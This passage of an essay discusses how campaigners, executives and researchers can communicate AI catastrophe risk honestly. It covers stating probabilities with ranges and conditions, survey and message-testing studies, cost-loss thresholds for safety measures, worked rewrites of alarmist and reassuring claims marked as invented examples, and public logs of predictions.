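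Well-leading can justify false reassurance as easily as false alarm. Moore recalls a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients about a cancer diagnosis, partly because they feared, without evidence, that the patients might kill themselves. An executive who expects the public to panic could use the same reasoning to call a 10% risk negligible.

### People who sound certain because they are

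Some speakers who sound certain aren't exaggerating. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they appear to mean it. Expressing doubts they don't have would make them less sincere. A critic can still call them overconfident, but that is an objection to their evidence and reasoning, and a softer tone wouldn't address it.

Their central claim is also conditional. They say that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) with anything like current methods, everyone will die. Suppose someone is 95% sure of that and thinks there is a 40% chance that anyone will build such a system by 2040. They would then put the chance that someone builds it by 2040 and it kills everyone at 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%. A listener who remembers only "everyone dies" will think the speaker's forecast was much more confident than it was.

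The condition also makes it clear that the recommended action is not to build superintelligence. People can then dispute the 95% and the 40% separately. Someone who agrees about what superintelligence would do but thinks nobody is close to building it would have less reason to hurry.

### Incredible certitude and the duty to inform

The economist Charles Manski has spent years criticising what he calls incredible certitude, meaning exact predictions that rest on weak data or unsupported assumptions. His best-known example is a forecast by the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed American laws will cost. Manski (2018) recounts in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* that in March 2010 the office predicted President Obama's health reforms would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, though nobody could know how millions of patients, employers and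 insurers would respond. Another economist had written that, with similar tax forecasts, one could often honestly report double the figure or half of it.

Manski considers several defences of this practice. One is that the public can't cope with uncertainty, which he finds poorly supported because people vary widely in how they handle it. Another is that a single figure simplifies decisions, which is true, but the decisions may be worse. Lastly, a figure that everybody accepts may help people coordinate, as when both parties in Congress argue from the same budget estimate. Manski worries that this arrangement could collapse once a disgruntled group points out how fragile the numbers are. He suggests that the CBO publish a low and a high estimate before that happens.

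In *Acceptance speech* (June 2026), Manski repeated that false certainty harms society. Governments that think they already know the answer see no value in further research and overlook strategies for coping with uncertainty. This is a problem for confident claims about AI in either direction, because a government that believes catastrophe is certain or impossible has little reason to pay for better tests.

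Fischhoff argues that experts have a duty to tell decision-makers candidly what they do and don't know. He illustrates the danger of vagueness with a 1951 American intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When the analyst Sherman Kent asked the colleagues who had approved those words what probability they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Fischhoff accepts that experts may suffer for their candor, and says that leaders should protect them.

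The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks gaining trust is the wrong goal. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says she wants more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else. People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much trust. In Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she adds that nobody can obtain trust directly, because the other party decides whether to give it. If an AI company drops a caveat and its approval rating goes up, that is a failure by O'Neill's standard, because people now rely on the company more than its evidence justifies.

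### One evening at Harvard

In a March 2026 survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, before and after an hour-long event with a very confident speaker. The speaker, Soares, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University based on the book, spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience.

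Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved up by one band. The effect was largest among people who knew little about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
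|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The share of people who were very or completely confident in their answers also rose, from 17% to 28%, and confidence grew most among those who had known little beforehand. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. It could equally mean that newcomers had heard one persuasive speaker and had not yet heard a good opponent.

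The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, AI researchers answering a similar question gave a median of 5%. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because people answering the Harvard question had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Someone who expects governments to regulate those companies could therefore answer 70% and still think the overall risk is much lower.

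Campaigners can fairly cite the survey as evidence that a firm message doesn't drive away a sympathetic audience. But everybody heard the same talk, so the survey can't show whether a speaker who said "I think it's 30%" would have persuaded fewer people. Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether people trusted Soares, and they didn't repeat the survey weeks later. Soares, who gave the talk, was also one of the researchers.

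### Do extinction warnings move people to act?

Raising someone's estimate of the risk doesn't necessarily get them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have attracted attention without producing a mass movement. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. There were three messages each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

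Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction came last overall. Extinction ranked highest among people aged 18 to 24, but even there it came only fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate an AI takeover to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

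The test compared topics, not degrees of certainty, so it doesn't show whether a campaigner should say "will" or "might". It does weaken the case for exaggeration, because if the topic itself puts people off, claiming to be surer about it may not help. But the scores are relative, so a message that most people rank last could still inspire a committed minority. Trippenbach and colleagues note that extinction warnings moved the existing AI safety community. The scores also reflect what people said would move them, not what they did. The test came almost a year before Coxon's post reached 150 million views, and interest may have grown since.

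Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children, in the hope that the resulting laws, such as compulsory testing and independent audits, will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Campaigners can honestly choose to talk about jobs if their claims are accurate and they don't hide their larger aim. It is harder to defend the recommendation to tell vivid stories of harm, such as those of young people who killed themselves after using chatbots, regardless of how common the harm is. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves note that these stories lead people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. A campaigner who tells such a story should also say how common the harm is, or that nobody knows.

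### Firm about action, open about facts

A speaker can choose more easily between caution and urgency by separating how likely the danger is from what people should do about it. *Broad Medical Uncertainty* gives the example of a patient who hears that a drug has between a 10% and a 70% chance of relieving chronic pain, and who may still be quite certain about wanting it.

Emergency services do the same. As Hurricane Harvey began to flood south-east Texas in August 2017, the US National Weather Service wrote, "This event is unprecedented & all impacts are unknown & beyond anything experienced." Readers were very unlikely to take this as a reason to relax. Manski praised the message at a National Academy of Sciences colloquium as an example of openness about uncertainty.

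Manski makes a similar point about climate policy in Northwestern University's *US climate policy should be thought of more like insurance* (2026). He thinks both the mainstream and contrarian camps claim more certainty than the science supports, and that neither needs to. People buy insurance because they don't know what will happen. He proposes weighing the cost of reducing emissions against the damage from climate change, with particular attention to the worst cases.

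The comparison between AI risk and insurance is imperfect. An insurer pays out after a fire, but nobody could collect after human extinction, so the money has to be spent on prevention, which may not work. Some preventive measures would also cost far more than an insurance premium.

A speaker can therefore be firmer about some measures than about others. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12% and thinks better evidence could move the figure anywhere from 2% to 30%. The table applies the cost-loss rule from the section on false alarms, with invented thresholds.

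| Measure | Worth doing if the chance is above | What the researcher can say |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the results of safety tests | 0.1% | "Do this now." |
| Let outsiders test models before release | 1% | "Do this now." |
| Halt the training of larger models | 10% | "I would do this, but a somewhat lower estimate would change my mind." |

The researcher can insist on the first two measures because no likely discovery would lower the risk below the level that justifies them. A halt, however, is justified at a risk of 12% but not at 8%, so a researcher who demands one as firmly as the publication of test results hides how much the case for a halt depends on an uncertain estimate.

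The thresholds also depend on values, so people who accept the same 12% may still disagree about a halt. Barimah thinks experts should present the evidence and leave the decision to the public and its representatives. Leaders of companies and campaigns can't stay that neutral because their job includes making recommendations, but they can say which parts rest on evidence and which on judgement about what matters.

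### Rewriting an alarm and a reassurance

A campaigner might say, "AI agents are going to shut down our hospitals. It's only a matter of time." An executive at an AI company might reply, "There is no realistic prospect of that. Our agents are safe." Neither gives a date or says what would count as shutting down hospitals, so no one can score either claim for accuracy. The figures and tests below are invented.

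The campaigner could say instead:

> "I think there is about a 15% chance that, by the end of 2028, AI agents acting without human instructions will cut at least 100 hospitals off from their computer systems for a day or more. Better evidence could move my estimate to anywhere between 5% and 35%. The evidence is thin, because it comes from two laboratory exercises and some smaller attacks. By the end of 2027, every hospital should be able to work for three days without its network. I would halve my estimate if independent testers spent six months trying to make agents do this and failed, and double it if an agent disabled even one hospital's network."

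And the executive could say:

> "We put the chance of that happening by the end of 2028 at about 3%, and better evidence could move that estimate to anywhere between 1% and 10%. We have moderate evidence about our own agents, which failed in all 200 trials on a copy of a hospital network, but poor evidence about other companies' agents, which we haven't tested. We see no reason to withdraw our agents from sale, but hospitals should be able to work for three days without their networks. If one of our agents succeeds in even one trial, we will suspend its access to hospitals and publish a new estimate within a week."

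Both statements now contain an event, a date, a probability with a range, the quality of the evidence, a recommended action and something that would change the speaker's mind. The estimates differ fivefold, but both speakers want hospitals to be able to work offline, which was not clear from the original statements. If preparing would prevent harm worth 100 times its cost when the event happens, it is worthwhile at any probability above 1%, and both estimates are well above that.

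Outsiders can also now examine the executive's evidence, which they couldn't do when the claim was only "our agents are safe". An agent that succeeded on average once in every thousand attempts would have an 82% chance of failing in all 200 trials, and agents in real use might make many thousands of attempts. A critic could reasonably ask for more trials before accepting the 3% figure.

These statements are too long for a placard or a television interview, so the campaigner might shorten theirs to "There's about a one-in-seven chance that AI agents will knock out 100 hospitals by the end of 2028. Every hospital must be able to run without its network." This version keeps the probability and the date, and it states the demand firmly. It leaves out the range and the quality of the evidence, which belong in the longer version.

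A speaker should test such a statement before using it. Fischhoff suggests asking a few people who resemble the intended audience to put it in their own words. If several of them say that the campaigner expects hospitals to go down, the wording needs revising. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* also advises setting a more specific goal than "inform people about AI risk" and asking for something the audience can actually do. Hospital managers can prepare to work offline, but most can't do much about how companies train AI.

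### Whose estimate is it?

Listeners need to know whether an estimate is the speaker's own or their institution's. John's point about spokespeople applies here, because someone who speaks for a panel may have to announce an estimate they don't share. They can do so honestly by saying, "The panel's estimate is 5%. Mine is higher, and I'll explain why if you ask me separately."

*To better enable others to avoid being misled when trying to learn* (O'Rourke, 2018), a blog post about John's paper, opens by stating that its views are the author's alone and always open to revision. Such a disclaimer works on a blog, where readers see it, but less well in the news, where one commentator presented Hubinger's explicitly personal estimate as a threat by Anthropic.

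An employee can make that mistake less likely by also stating the employer's position, for example, "My own estimate is 15%. My company has not published one." If the company has surveyed its staff, it could report the spread, for example that 12 senior safety researchers gave answers from 2% to 25%, with a median of 8%. The public would learn more from that than from a single corporate figure, which would hide the researchers' disagreement.

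A chief executive can't easily separate a personal estimate of risk from the company's, because people reasonably assume that the person in charge acts on what they believe. An executive who gives a personal estimate of 25% should also say whether the company uses that figure when it decides what to release. If the company uses 5% instead, the executive should publicly explain why.

### Keeping a log

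A speaker who wants credit for being well calibrated needs a record that others can check. Fischhoff reports that the US National Research Council recommended that intelligence analysts routinely give probabilities precise enough to compare with what happened. Similarly, a company or campaign group could publish a log of every claim it makes about AI risk. Each entry would give the exact words, the date, whose estimate it is, what would count as the event happening, and who will decide whether it has. The organization would add revisions below the original entry and never delete it.

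The campaigner's entry on hospitals might develop like this:

| Date | Chance by the end of 2028 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 15% | First statement |
| 1 January 2028 | 8% | Half the time has passed without an attack; no change of view |
| 1 April 2028 | 12% | An agent disabled one hospital's network, so the estimate doubles from about 6% |
| 31 December 2028 | Did not happen | An outside reviewer checked hospitals' reports |

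The fall from 15% to 8% is consistent with the original estimate. If the risk is spread evenly over two years and the first passes without an attack, only about 8% remains for the second. Unless the campaigner explains this when giving the lower figure, a critic could call it an admission that the campaigner had exaggerated. The rise in April follows a rule the campaigner had announced beforehand, which makes it harder to dismiss as a reaction to the news.

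Whoever scores the log should weight each probability by how long it stood. Otherwise a speaker could say 60% for two years, cut it to 1% in the last week, and claim an excellent score when the event doesn't happen. The log can also include ranges, such as for the number of people a new model will put out of work, as long as the speaker says how likely the true number is to fall inside each range.

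Speakers can still mislead people if they choose which predictions to log. A company might record 50 easy predictions about its products and leave out its prediction about catastrophe. An outside body could prevent this by asking every major company and its critics the same questions on the same day each year.

Few members of the public would read such a log. Moore observes that people mostly judge experts through intermediaries they trust, such as a parliamentary inquiry, a news organisation or a campaign group. During the AIDS crisis, ACT UP activists learned enough about clinical trials to challenge the researchers on behalf of patients. People who play that role for AI would need the original wording of a company's claims, which the log would supply. When a claim fails, the company should itself record the failure before an intermediary does.
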